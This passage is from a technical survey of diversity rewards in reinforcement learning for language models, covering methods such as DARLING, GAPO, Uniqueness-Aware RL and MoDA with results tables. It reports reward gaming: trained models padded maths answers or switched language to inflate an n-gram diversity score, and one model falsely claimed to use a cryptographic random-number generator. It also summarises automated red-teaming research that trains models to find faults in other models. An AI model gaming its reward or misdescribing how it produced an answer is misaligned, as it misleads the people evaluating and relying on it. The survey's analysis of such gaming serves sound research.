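The measurements fit this contrast. During training, UCB-Con solved more questions and accumulated more distinct answers than Batch. But within a group of eight answers to an unsolved question, Batch averaged 5.39 distinct answers, compared with 4.86 for UCB-Con and 4.81 for GRPO. On solved questions, all three averaged about 2.3.

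The next table shows test results at the end of training, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@32, in percent.

| Model and training set | GRPO | UCB-Con | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easy | 21.5, 39.5 | 22.8, 41.7 | 23.8, 42.6 |
| Llama, medium | 19.6, 36.2 | 24.2, 39.3 | 22.7, 41.0 |
| Qwen, easy | 38.1, 59.3 | 39.1, 57.8 | 38.2, 61.0 |
| Qwen, medium | 39.9, 58.0 | 41.9, 58.9 | 41.2, 59.4 |

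Of these three methods, UCB-Con had the best pass@1 in three of the four settings, and Batch had the best pass@32 in all four. So it seems better to compare answers with all of training for a single attempt, and within the group for many attempts. Some gaps are small, though. On Qwen's medium set, Batch led UCB-Con by half a point on pass@32, which is less than the variation between runs.

The gains in pass@32 also depend on when training stops. With Llama on the medium set, pass@32 peaked at 47.4% for ordinary GRPO, 46.9% for Batch and 44.8% for UCB-Con. All three then declined, and GRPO fell furthest, to 36.2%. In this setting, the exploration methods mainly slowed a late loss of variety, and stopping GRPO earlier would have preserved more variety than either method had left at the end of training.

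Song and colleagues also collected 996 questions that Llama had failed in all 512 attempts. The exploration methods had a larger advantage over GRPO on these questions during training, but none of the methods meaningfully improved the test results.

Their theoretical analysis explains when counting answers should help. It treats each line of reasoning as a separate option and groups the options that lead to the same answer. If trying one option gives no information about others in its group, the amount of trial and error needed grows, in the worst case, with the enormous number of lines of reasoning. If one try is enough to identify the whole group, it depends only on the number of answers. Real models probably fall in between, since training on one solution affects similar solutions but not every route to the same answer.

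### How far back to count

A designer who bases bonuses on history must also decide when to reset it. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compared counts kept throughout training with counts that restart in each episode, in environments that change between episodes. Permanent counts worked better when the value of a situation varied little from one episode to the next, and restarting worked better when it varied a lot. For example, if a key is always in the same room, the agent has no reason to keep searching the others. If the key moves every episode, the agent needs to search familiar rooms again, but with permanent counts the bonus for doing so has run out.

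The same choice arises in automated testing of language models, where one model learns to write prompts that expose faults in another. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to repeat a few successful prompts. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added a reward for prompts unlike all those generated so far in training. One part of the reward penalizes shared sequences of words, and the other penalizes similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

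When the target model's task was to continue a text, this reward produced more variety on both measures than earlier reinforcement-learning methods, with about the same success at finding faults. Making the prompt-writing model more random was less effective. A bonus for randomness alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. Memory of past prompts therefore seems to add variety that randomness does not. But the evaluation used the same two kinds of similarity as the reward, so some of the improvement was to be expected.

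Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, built their own version of this reward that used only the last ten batches of prompts. They measured variety as the average difference between embeddings. The model scored 0.24 before reinforcement learning, 0.02 after training with no novelty reward, and 0.08 after training with the ten-batch version, so the reward recovered only part of the lost variety.

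Their own method had the model write a sequence of prompts and rewarded each one for differing from the most similar earlier prompt in that sequence. Variety reached 0.14 or 0.15, depending on the similarity measure. Part of this improvement came from the method's other changes to the reward, which had already raised variety to 0.11 without the shorter reference set.

These results don't show whether a ten-batch history works better than a complete one, because the two teams used different models, tasks and measures of variety, and neither team varied only the length of the history. With a ten-batch window, a model could rotate through a few kinds of prompt, returning to each one after its earlier examples had left the window. With a complete history, comparisons take longer as the collection grows, and most common phrases will eventually have appeared, so even a prompt with a new idea may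 score as familiar.

### When variety teaches nothing

A rarity bonus can reward the wrong behaviour even when its counts are perfect. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives the example of a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, and its digits and colours change when the agent presses buttons. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode and already knows the rule that controls the display.

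Each observation is one of four symbols, and the agent earns a count bonus that shrinks each time a symbol repeats. After inspection, every observation is the same symbol, except possibly the initial answer and the ring of the alarm. In play mode, the agent can earn more by dividing its observations among several symbols. H observations of one symbol earn about 2√H in total, while H observations split evenly between two symbols earn about 2.8√H.

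Over 10,000 steps, an agent that inspects can earn a total bonus of at most 202, while one that plays can earn at least 278. Viteri and colleagues proved that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes this bonus skips inspection.

Inspection is still the more informative choice. An agent that inspects learns the rule, so it can work out how the display would have behaved. Without inspecting, it can't work out whether the alarm will ring, because even a long silence doesn't rule out a later ring. A reward for reducing uncertainty about the alarm favours inspection over any fixed number of steps.

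The proof concerns the best possible policies under the bonus, so it doesn't show how often a trained agent would make this mistake. It does rule out drift as the cause, because the policies in the proof can use the full history of observations, which includes every count. Adding the counts to the state, as SOFE does, would therefore not help. The bonus depends on how often each symbol has appeared, not on whether the symbol revealed anything about the alarm.

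## Rewarding outputs for differing from others in the same group

Song and colleagues' Batch penalty compares final answers, which works for maths because two answers either match or don't. Jokes, stories and advice have no final answer, so the trainer needs another way to decide whether two outputs are the same. DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) uses a classifier to label whether two outputs mean essentially the same thing.

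### DARLING step by step

For each prompt, the trainer samples eight outputs and sorts them into classes with the same meaning. Each output's difference score is the share of the other seven that belong to different classes. The trainer multiplies this score by the output's quality to get the reward, then subtracts the group's mean reward.

In the earlier example of four programming jokes, the two "bug" jokes have difference scores of 2/3 and the other two have scores of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.6, their rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.5, so training makes the two "bug" jokes less likely and the other two more likely.

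Li and colleagues tested DARLING on the same 10,000 user prompts as their GRPO runs, with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table shows results for the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two columns are win rates in percent, and the last is the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
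|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division by σ | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Ordinary GRPO more than halved the number of distinct answers, while DARLING kept it slightly above its starting level. DARLING also leaves out the division by σ, so the third row is needed to judge its gains in quality. Leaving out the division accounts by itself for more than half of DARLING's lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval and nearly all of its lead in creative writing. The diversity reward accounts for almost all of the gain in variety.

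Counting distinct answers favours DARLING, because its classifier was trained on the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's. On a set of hard prompts outside creative writing, DARLING's win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for GRPO, though the margins of error overlap.

The 70-billion-parameter model started with less variety, at 2.95 distinct answers. GRPO reduced this to 2.31 and DARLING raised it to 4.26. When Li and colleagues asked the original model four times to name one website for buying a leather wallet, it always answered Amazon. After training with DARLING, its four answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy.

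The maths results are better evidence, because pass@k does not depend on the classifier's measure of difference. Dividing by σ also had little effect on those results. Li and colleagues trained the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Base on 10,000 problems, using a new classifier for mathematical solutions. A wrong solution has a quality of 0, so it gets no reward however unusual it is.

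Averaged over four competitions, DARLING's pass@1 was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's on the smaller model and 1.9 points higher on the larger one. The gains in pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, were 7.6 and 10.2 points. On HMMT, the hardest of the four, the smaller model's pass@128 was 27.1% before training, 26.7% after GRPO and 39.2% after DARLING.

### Multiplying or adding

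A designer could also add the difference score to the quality score, with weight w. Suppose a nonsense answer that nobody else gave has quality 0 and difference 1, while a perfect answer that half its groupmates also gave has quality 1 and difference 0.5. Adding gives w for the nonsense answer and 1 + 0.5w for the perfect one, so the nonsense answer wins if w is above 2. Multiplying the two scores gives 0 and 0.5, so the nonsense answer can't win.

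Multiplying quality by difference can still reward a worse answer more than a better one. A unique answer of quality 0.6 would get a reward of 0.6 and beat the perfect but common answer. Multiplication also penalizes difference when quality scores are negative, as they can be with many reward models. If two answers both have a quality score of −2, the more unusual one gets the lower reward because its −2 is multiplied by a larger difference score.

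Li and colleagues chose multiplication mainly because the two scores have different scales, and adding them requires a well-chosen weight. When they tried adding, they first standardized both scores.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 53.2 | 69.2 | 5.23 |
| Multiplying | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

The gaps are small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying rather than adding. Standardizing the quality scores may have lowered the adding version's performance, since dividing noisy scores by their standard deviation hurt results elsewhere in the same study. The practical advantage of multiplying is that it leaves one fewer number to tune.

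The two methods differ most when every answer in a group is wrong. Multiplying the scores then gives every answer zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds the scores partly for this reason, since differences in diversity still produce updates when all the answers are right or all are wrong. But when all are wrong, those updates can only favour the more unusual mistakes. That may help a model that keeps failing in the same way, but it doesn't guide the model towards the right answer.

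### Giving more weight to rare strategies

Two solutions can differ in nearly every line and still use the same idea. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Applying the quadratic formula is the same strategy whether a student writes it out in three steps or one, but factoring the equation is a different strategy.

Their method, Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning, gives all eight attempts at a problem to a larger language model, which groups them by strategy. The trainer then calculates the usual GRPO advantage and multiplies it by

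1 / f^α

where f is the number of attempts in the same cluster and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 1, a correct solution that shares its strategy with two other attempts gets a third of its normal advantage, and one with a unique strategy gets all of it.

Uniqueness-Aware RL is much like DARLING, but DARLING changes the reward before subtracting the mean, while Uniqueness-Aware RL changes the advantage afterwards. The order matters if, for example, all eight attempts are correct, six share one strategy and the other two are each unique. DARLING gives the six a reward of 2/7 and the two a reward of 1, which become advantages of −0.18 and +0.54. Under Uniqueness-Aware RL, all eight have the same reward, so their advantages are zero and remain zero when multiplied by a weight.

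Uniqueness-Aware RL therefore never makes a correct solution less likely for being common, but it also can't encourage variety on problems the model always solves. DARLING can encourage variety on those problems, but it does so by making common correct solutions less likely. This seems acceptable in creative writing, where a repeated answer has little value. It is harder to justify in maths if most users will ask for only one solution.

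Hu and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths, physics or medical problems. They averaged pass@k over all values of k up to a limit. The table shows this average for Qwen2.5-7B with a limit of 64. AIME is a mathematics competition, and HLE is the maths portion of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test.

| Training | AIME | HLE | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
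| None | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.555 |
| GRPO | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.228 | 0.560 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.236 | 0.564 |

The gains are clear in maths and small elsewhere. On HLE, they shrink as the number of attempts grows. With up to 256 attempts, the model trained with this method and the original model both averaged 0.291, while the GRPO model averaged 0.273. On Qwen3-8B with up to 64 attempts, the method scored 0.217 on HLE, compared with 0.201 for DAPO, and 0.365 in physics, compared with 0.361.

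To check whether the model had learned different strategies, the researchers collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and counted how many of those methods appeared in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five methods, while the original found two. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers compared the trained model only with the original and not with a model trained with GRPO.

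Hu and colleagues also found that their method kept entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, higher than GRPO did. Higher entropy alone is weak evidence of better reasoning. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found that two other diversity methods, R1-Zero-Div and DQO, raised entropy substantially without corresponding gains in reasoning.

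### GAPO and choosing evenly from a list

Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked three commercial models to pick a country from a list. With one wording of the request, ChatGPT-4o picked Japan 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.5 picked Japan 87%, and Gemini 2.5 picked Germany 82%.

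Their method, Group-Aware Policy Optimization or GAPO, rewards answers that are rare within the group. If the list has L items, a valid answer gets

1 − (f − 1/L)

where f is its share of the valid answers in the group. An answer that isn't on the list gets −1. Suppose the list has four colours and the eight answers are five reds, two blues and one green. Each red gets 0.625, each blue gets 1, and the green gets 1.125. Blue gets exactly 1 because a quarter of the answers are blue, which is the share it would have under an even choice.

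Anschel and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 to choose from lists of 4 to 12 items. On lists from new categories, the trained models chose much more evenly than the originals or the commercial models. Training also made answers more varied when the question had no list. The 32-billion-parameter model gave an average of 147 different answers, up from 24, when asked 500 times to name something such as a city or a food. Across eight creative-writing tasks, the average distance between the embeddings of its outputs rose from 0.20 to 0.41.

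GAPO does not score quality because it treats all valid answers as equally good. This is reasonable for items on a list, but some poems are better than others. Anschel and colleagues did not measure whether the more varied poems and jokes were any good, but they did check performance on standard benchmarks, using about 200 questions from each. On grade-school maths, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% when the marking required an exact format, but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% when it didn't. The model apparently became less consistent in formatting its answers without getting worse at the maths.

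### Should wrong outputs be in the comparison?

GAPO measures rarity only among valid answers. Hu and colleagues aim to reward rare correct strategies, but they measure rarity among all eight attempts, including the wrong ones. As a result, a correct solution can get less credit than another whose strategy is more common among the correct attempts.

Suppose that of eight attempts to solve an equation, three succeed by factoring, one succeeds with the quadratic formula, and four use the formula but make mistakes. For each attempt, the table shows the share of other attempts that use a different strategy.

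| Correct solution | Compared with correct attempts only | Compared with all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| Quadratic formula | 1 | 3/7 |

Among the correct solutions, the formula is rare and gets the higher score. When wrong attempts are included, the formula becomes the most common strategy and factoring gets the higher score. The weights in Uniqueness-Aware RL change in the same way. With α = 1, including wrong attempts lowers the formula's weight from 1 to 1/5, while factoring's weight stays at 1/3.

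For tasks with a reliable checker, comparing correct solutions only with one another seems better if the aim is to succeed by several methods. The successful attempt with the formula contains something rare that the four failures lacked. Counting every attempt still has some merit, because the model already tries the formula often and hardly needs encouragement to try it more.

*DSDR* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus only to correct solutions, so an unusual mistake earns nothing. But it measures each solution's distance from the whole group, so the reversal in the table can still happen. It also caps the bonus to keep it from outweighing correctness. The cap doesn't limit the size of the update when all the solutions are correct, because dividing by σ then scales even a tiny bonus up to a full-sized advantage, as with Niu and colleagues' tie-breaking ranks.

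Uniqueness-Aware RL also applies its weights to the negative advantages of wrong attempts. With α = 1, each of four attempts with the same faulty strategy gets a quarter of the penalty for a one-off mistake, so the most common error receives the smallest penalty per attempt.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, do the opposite. Their method, EDAS, leaves correct answers alone and compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers. If p is the share of the N wrong answers that are the same as a given one, the method adds this amount to that answer's negative advantage:

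0.4 × S × (−ln p − H) / ln N

Here S is the average size of the penalties, and H is the average of −ln p over the wrong answers. Suppose six attempts are wrong, of which four answer 9, one answers 0 and one answers 41. The penalty for answering 9 rises by about 10%, and the penalties for the other two fall by about 21%. If all six give the same wrong answer, the penalty rises by 20%. A limit on the adjustment prevents any wrong answer from getting a positive advantage.

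The idea came from the observation that models improve more on problems where their initial mistakes are varied. This is only a correlation, and varied mistakes may simply be a sign that the model can learn to solve the problem. The training results are stronger evidence. On seven maths benchmarks, adding EDAS to DAPO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 47.8% to 54.1%. The gain was only 1.9 points on Qwen3-4B, and 1.6 points when EDAS was added to ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B.

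EDAS and Uniqueness-Aware RL both improved results while treating repeated mistakes in opposite ways. The results don't strictly conflict, because EDAS defines a repeat by final answer and Uniqueness-Aware RL defines it by strategy. Still, the logic of EDAS is easier to defend, since a designer who wants variety has no reason to penalize a model's most common mistake less than its others.

### Average distance, nearest neighbour or marginal contribution

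DARLING scores an output by its average distance from the other outputs in its group. A reward can instead use only the distance to the nearest one, as novelty search does when k = 1. It can also use an output's marginal contribution, which is how much the group's variety would fall without that output.

The table applies these scores to the four jokes, with a distance of 0 between the two "bug" jokes and 1 between any other pair.

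| Score | Each "bug" joke | Each other joke |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 2/3 | 1 |
| Distance to the nearest groupmate | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution to the group's average distance | −1/6 | +1/6 |

When outputs are grouped into classes of equivalents, the nearest-groupmate score only separates unique outputs from repeated ones. An output with one duplicate and an output with six both get 0. Average distance gives them different scores, which provides more information for training.

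When distances are graded, average distance gives little credit for filling a gap, as in novelty search with k = 199. It can even favour a duplicated extreme over an original output in the middle. If three outputs are at 0, one is at 5 and two are at 10, each output at 10 has an average distance of 7 from the others, while the output at 5 has an average of 5. Scoring by distance to the nearest groupmate gives the output at 5 a score of 5 and all the others 0. Wan and colleagues prefer averaging for its stability, but they reject a different alternative, the distance to the most different groupmate, which one strange output can inflate for everyone.

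Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, use marginal contributions to train a model that rewrites worked solutions. They compare only valid rewrites, meaning those with a correct answer and sound reasoning. For a group of m valid outputs, where m is at least 3, a little algebra shows that an output's marginal contribution equals

2/(m − 2) × (its average distance − the group's average distance)

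This is the average-distance score with the mean subtracted, multiplied by a constant that depends on m, so the two approaches always rank outputs in the same order. Wang and colleagues then replace negative contributions with zero, so the two "bug" jokes would get no bonus, whether slightly or heavily redundant.

The two approaches differ when the measure of variety is more complex. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates each output's average similarity s to the others, measures the group's variety as the average of −ln(1 + s), and adds to each output's advantage its marginal contribution to that variety. Because the logarithm flattens out as s grows, a small drop in similarity adds more variety for a rare output than for a common one. SetPO compares all the attempts, so wrong ones can earn the bonus too. If every attempt is wrong, it makes the more unusual failures more likely.

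With six attempts per problem, SetPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8% when added to GRPO, and from 51.7% to 53.8% when added to DAPO. In an arithmetic puzzle with many possible solutions, a smaller model found at least two solutions to 415 problems, up from 351. These gains are over methods with no diversity term, so they don't show that SetPO's score works better than average distance. Gao and colleagues proved that subtracting the group mean can weaken or cancel the effect of any such score.

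### When only one output is valid

On hard problems, groups with exactly one correct solution are common. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, about two thirds of groups of eight with at least one correct solution have only one. That solution is the most valuable output in the group, but it has no other correct solution to differ from.

When only one of eight attempts is correct, comparing it with the wrong attempts can reduce or eliminate what the model learns from it. Suppose the classifier or judge groups three of the seven wrong attempts with the correct one. Under DARLING, the correct solution's reward falls from 1 to 4/7. Under Uniqueness-Aware RL with α = 1, its advantage falls from 2.65 to 0.66. If all seven wrong attempts were grouped with it, its reward under DARLING would be zero and the model would learn nothing from it.

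DSDR avoids the problem because it divides by σ. When one of eight outputs has a positive reward and the rest have zero, that output's advantage is 2.65 whatever the size of its bonus.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that GAPO includes each answer in the group it is compared with. A lone valid answer therefore makes up 100% of the valid answers and gets 1/L, the lowest reward a valid answer can get. Dividing by σ offsets this low reward here too, because the seven invalid answers all get −1.

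Wang and colleagues set the diversity reward to zero when fewer than two outputs are valid. A lone valid output still receives its reward for being correct.

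## How difference is measured and how the measure is gamed

Every diversity reward needs a rule that scores how different two texts are. Any such rule measures only some differences, and training favours whichever of those is easiest to produce. If the rule compares wording, for example, the model can earn the reward by rephrasing the same idea.

| Measure | What it largely ignores | A cheap way to score higher |
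|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | Meaning | Paraphrase, switch language or add text |
| Embedding distance | Small changes that decide whether an answer is right | Change the tone or setting |
| Trained classifier | How far apart two texts are | Give a new reason for the same suggestion |
| Language-model judge | Whatever its instructions leave out | Call the same method by another name |
| Code-similarity tool | Variable names, layout and comments | Rearrange or add code |

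### How each measure works

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. In DARLING, Li and colleagues tested one that scores each output by the share of its four-word sequences that appear in no other output in its group. Self-BLEU measures overlap by scoring each text against the others with BLEU, a formula for comparing a machine translation with human ones, so a lower Self-BLEU means more variety.

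A measure based on shared four-word sequences treats "The cat sat on the mat" and "A cat was sitting upon a rug" as completely different, because they have no such sequence in common. Replacing every fourth word of a text changes all of its four-word sequences, even though three quarters of the words stay the same. If all 100 of an answer's four-word sequences also appear in the other answers in its group, padding it with 100 new words can raise its score from 0 to 0.5.

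Embedding distance usually depends on the angle between two embeddings, so a close paraphrase scores as nearly identical. But an embedding mixes subject, tone and language, and a change in any of them can increase the distance. A reversed sign that ruins a proof may hardly change the distance.

Li and colleagues trained DARLING's yes-or-no classifier on 1,000 pairs that people had labelled, and it agreed with people on 78% of another 100 pairs. A group of eight outputs contains 28 pairs, so at that rate the classifier would disagree with people on about six of them. The maths version scored 89%, but its labels came from a language model, so the higher score doesn't show that it matches human judgement better.

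The trained models' answers suggest how a model might exploit such a classifier. In the leather-wallet example, the user asked for no reasoning, but after training with DARLING every answer gave reasons, and the two that chose Bellroy gave different ones. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the trained model chose 53 in two of four answers. Three of the four said that the number came from a cryptographic random-number generator, which is almost certainly false. These few examples can't show that the classifier caused this, since reward models for quality often favour longer answers too.

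A language-model judge is more flexible, because the designer can describe in words which differences matter. But GPT-4o and o1-mini agreed with people less often than the small classifier did, and Li and colleagues considered a judge too slow to use during training. Judges that grade quality also miss some flaws. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that one method of training a story-writing model on such grades raised the model's score for repeated word sequences from 11.5 to 13.6, and attributes this kind of gaming to judges that overlook repetition.

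A designer can measure how much programs differ with a plagiarism detector. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of symbols for its structure, such as loops and assignments, and looks for matching stretches. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) compares JPlag with word overlap on two pairs of programs that find the largest value in a list. JPlag gives a similarity of 1 to the first pair, whose programs differ mainly in variable names, and 0.68 to the second, whose programs have different structures. Word overlap ranks the pairs in the opposite order, scoring the first 0.45 and the second 0.56.

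### Replacing the classifier with word sequences

Li and colleagues ran DARLING with the four-word measure in place of the classifier. The table's first three results columns are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended tasks, and the last two are for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over four maths competitions.

| Diversity reward | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Distinct answers | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@128 |
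|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Four-word sequences | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Classifier | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 | 26.9 | 61.0 |

In open-ended tasks, the model's answers stayed good when it was rewarded for varied four-word sequences, but it gave far fewer distinct answers than when a classifier rewarded differences in meaning. Training with the classifier also led to slightly more varied wording, with 96.0% distinct four-word sequences compared with 95.6%.

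In maths, the model often gamed the four-word measure by writing in another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. In one example, it gave its final answer and then discussed which parts had been confusing, what it had learned and how hard the problem would be in a competition for schoolchildren.

Multiplying by quality in DARLING didn't prevent this, because the maths checker checks only the final answer. A correct solution keeps its full quality score of 1 however much irrelevant text follows it. Masking the final answer, which closed a loophole in the rarity bonus, wouldn't help because the padding is outside the answer. In open-ended tasks, the reward model scores the whole output and can lower the score for irrelevant text, which may be why quality held up there.

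Pass@1 fell only slightly, from 23.4% to 22.5%, and three of the four competitions have just 30 problems each. The padded solutions and the classifier's 4.4-point lead are stronger evidence against the four-word measure.

A narrower measure can have a similar problem. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewarded variety in named entities, such as people and places. The trained model used more than twice as many unique entities as the baseline. The researchers also tried penalizing stories that strayed from the baseline's usual number of entities. This removes the reward for adding names, but a model can still be rewarded for reusing a plot with new names.

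### Length that looks like difference

Padding can affect a measure even when the model isn't exploiting it. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, studied models that write two lines of reasoning within one answer and then combine them. Ordinary training made the two lines nearly redundant, and a language-model judge gave 62% of 1,156 pairs a similarity score of at least 0.9.

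Rewarding low Jaccard similarity is an obvious remedy, but it also rewards differences in length and word choice. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Suppose one line of reasoning uses 40 distinct words, and another explains the same steps at greater length, using those 40 and 60 more. Their similarity is 40/100, so the measure rates them as 60% different even though the method is identical.

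Qian and colleagues instead gave the reward when the two lines began with different tokens, the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The first token influences everything after it, and a longer explanation can't increase the reward. They applied the reward in only two of every ten training steps.

The model with the first-token reward averaged 51.3% over seven maths scores. The version with whole-text Jaccard averaged 47.8%, below both versions with no diversity reward (48.5% and 49.3%). This supports the warning about whole-text measures, although it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of word choice. The case for using the first token is weaker, because nearly half of its two-point lead over the better version without a diversity reward comes from one of the seven scores.

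The first token is also easy to game, since a model can start one line with "First" and the other with "Consider" and then write the same thing in both. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that different openings can lead to the same strategy. In their example of success, one line solves r⁵ = r by factoring, and the other offers a "geometric interpretation" that relies on the same equation, r⁴ = 1.

### Rewarding different programs

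Le Bronnec and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with JPlag diversity as the only reward. This measure is one minus the average similarity between programs. Diversity rose quickly, and the share of working programs collapsed. This is unsurprising, because there are many more ways to write a broken program than a working one.

They then added several diversity rewards to the reward for passing tests, including one based on the Vendi score. This score estimates how many effectively different outputs a set contains. To calculate it, the program puts the similarities between all n outputs in a table, divides the table by n, and finds its eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_n, which show how the set's variety is spread over independent directions. The score is

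exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

Four identical outputs score 1, and four with nothing in common score 4. For the four programming jokes, with a similarity of 1 between the two "bug" jokes and 0 between all other pairs, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. The score is 2.83, slightly below 3 because one of the three kinds of joke appears twice. The formula takes a similarity measure as input, so it misses any difference that the measure misses. Le Bronnec and colleagues measured similarity using embeddings of the code.

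| Reward added to correctness | pass@1 | pass@100 | JPlag diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 90.5 | 0.301 | 1.21 |
| Entropy | 74.3 | 87.6 | 0.302 | 1.20 |
| Vendi score | 76.3 | 90.0 | 0.285 | 1.19 |
| Different words | 86.5 | 98.4 | 0.457 | 1.52 |
| JPlag diversity | 93.2 | 99.3 | 0.822 | 1.82 |

The JPlag reward did best on every measure. The Vendi reward didn't raise the Vendi score, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether a higher Vendi score would be useful.

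Counting words worked much better here than in maths, probably because Le Bronnec and colleagues removed comments and other descriptive text before comparing the programs, so the model couldn't raise its score by adding them.

They also checked for superficial gaming. The programs were about as long as those from other training methods. Variety also rose among working programs. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, their JPlag diversity reached 0.921, compared with 0.275 when training rewarded only correctness. But the reward also used JPlag, so this score can't rule out superficial changes that raise the score. For one problem, JPlag's groups corresponded to three recognizable methods, but one of the three programs also contained an unnecessary check for repeated numbers, which could lower its measured similarity without changing its method.

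The size of the gain also depended heavily on the benchmark. The JPlag reward raised pass@1 on MBPP by 7 to 21 points over training on correctness alone for the three models tested. On two harder sets of problems, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.4. Le Bronnec and colleagues warn that models can learn to exploit incomplete tests during training, so stricter tests on MBPP would help show how much of the large gain is real.

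### Requiring quality before difference pays

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines a quality threshold with a list of penalties. Its method, MoDA, samples six answers to each prompt, telling the model it is "role 1" for the first, "role 2" for the second, and so on. Each answer's difference score is its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. The model is meant to answer normally when it is given no role number.

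An answer gets its difference score only if its quality reaches a threshold set separately for each prompt. A reward model scores five answers from a frozen copy of the starting model, and the threshold is

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. An unusual answer gets full credit for being unusual if it scores 3.6 but none if it scores 3.4. This threshold is below the starting model's average of 5, so the gate excludes bad answers but lets mediocre ones through.

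The total reward is

quality + 100 × gate × difference − penalties

The gate is 1 if the answer reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Penalties apply to answers that are longer than 512 tokens, are in the wrong language, or have formatting faults such as mentioning the role number.

The next table compares versions of the reward on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is the average over seven standard benchmarks, first without role numbers and then with them. Distance is the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

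| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Difference only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × difference | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × difference | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × difference | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with the gate | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

Simply adding the scores worked at a weight of 1 but failed badly at 10. With the gate, the model kept its accuracy even at a weight of 100, which is good evidence that the threshold matters. The highest distances came from models that had almost stopped giving correct answers.

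In the main experiment, which trained for longer, MoDA's embedding distance reached 0.482, compared with 0.132 for the original model and 0.274 for the best competing method. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original gave 18. However, a separate classifier's variety score rose only from 0.400 to 0.472. Because the reward used embedding distance, the classifier's smaller gain is probably a better guide to how much variety increased.

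The method did less well when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering. Distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but the benchmark's quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39, even though variety counts toward that score. Quality fell less on a test of generating scientific hypotheses, from 3.93 to 3.71.

For image generation, *GARDO* (2025) multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the nearest other image in the group, but only when the advantage is positive. An unusual image that scores below the group's average therefore gets no bonus for being different. That average rises as the model improves, whereas MoDA's threshold stays fixed.

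### Exploits that a list of penalties can miss

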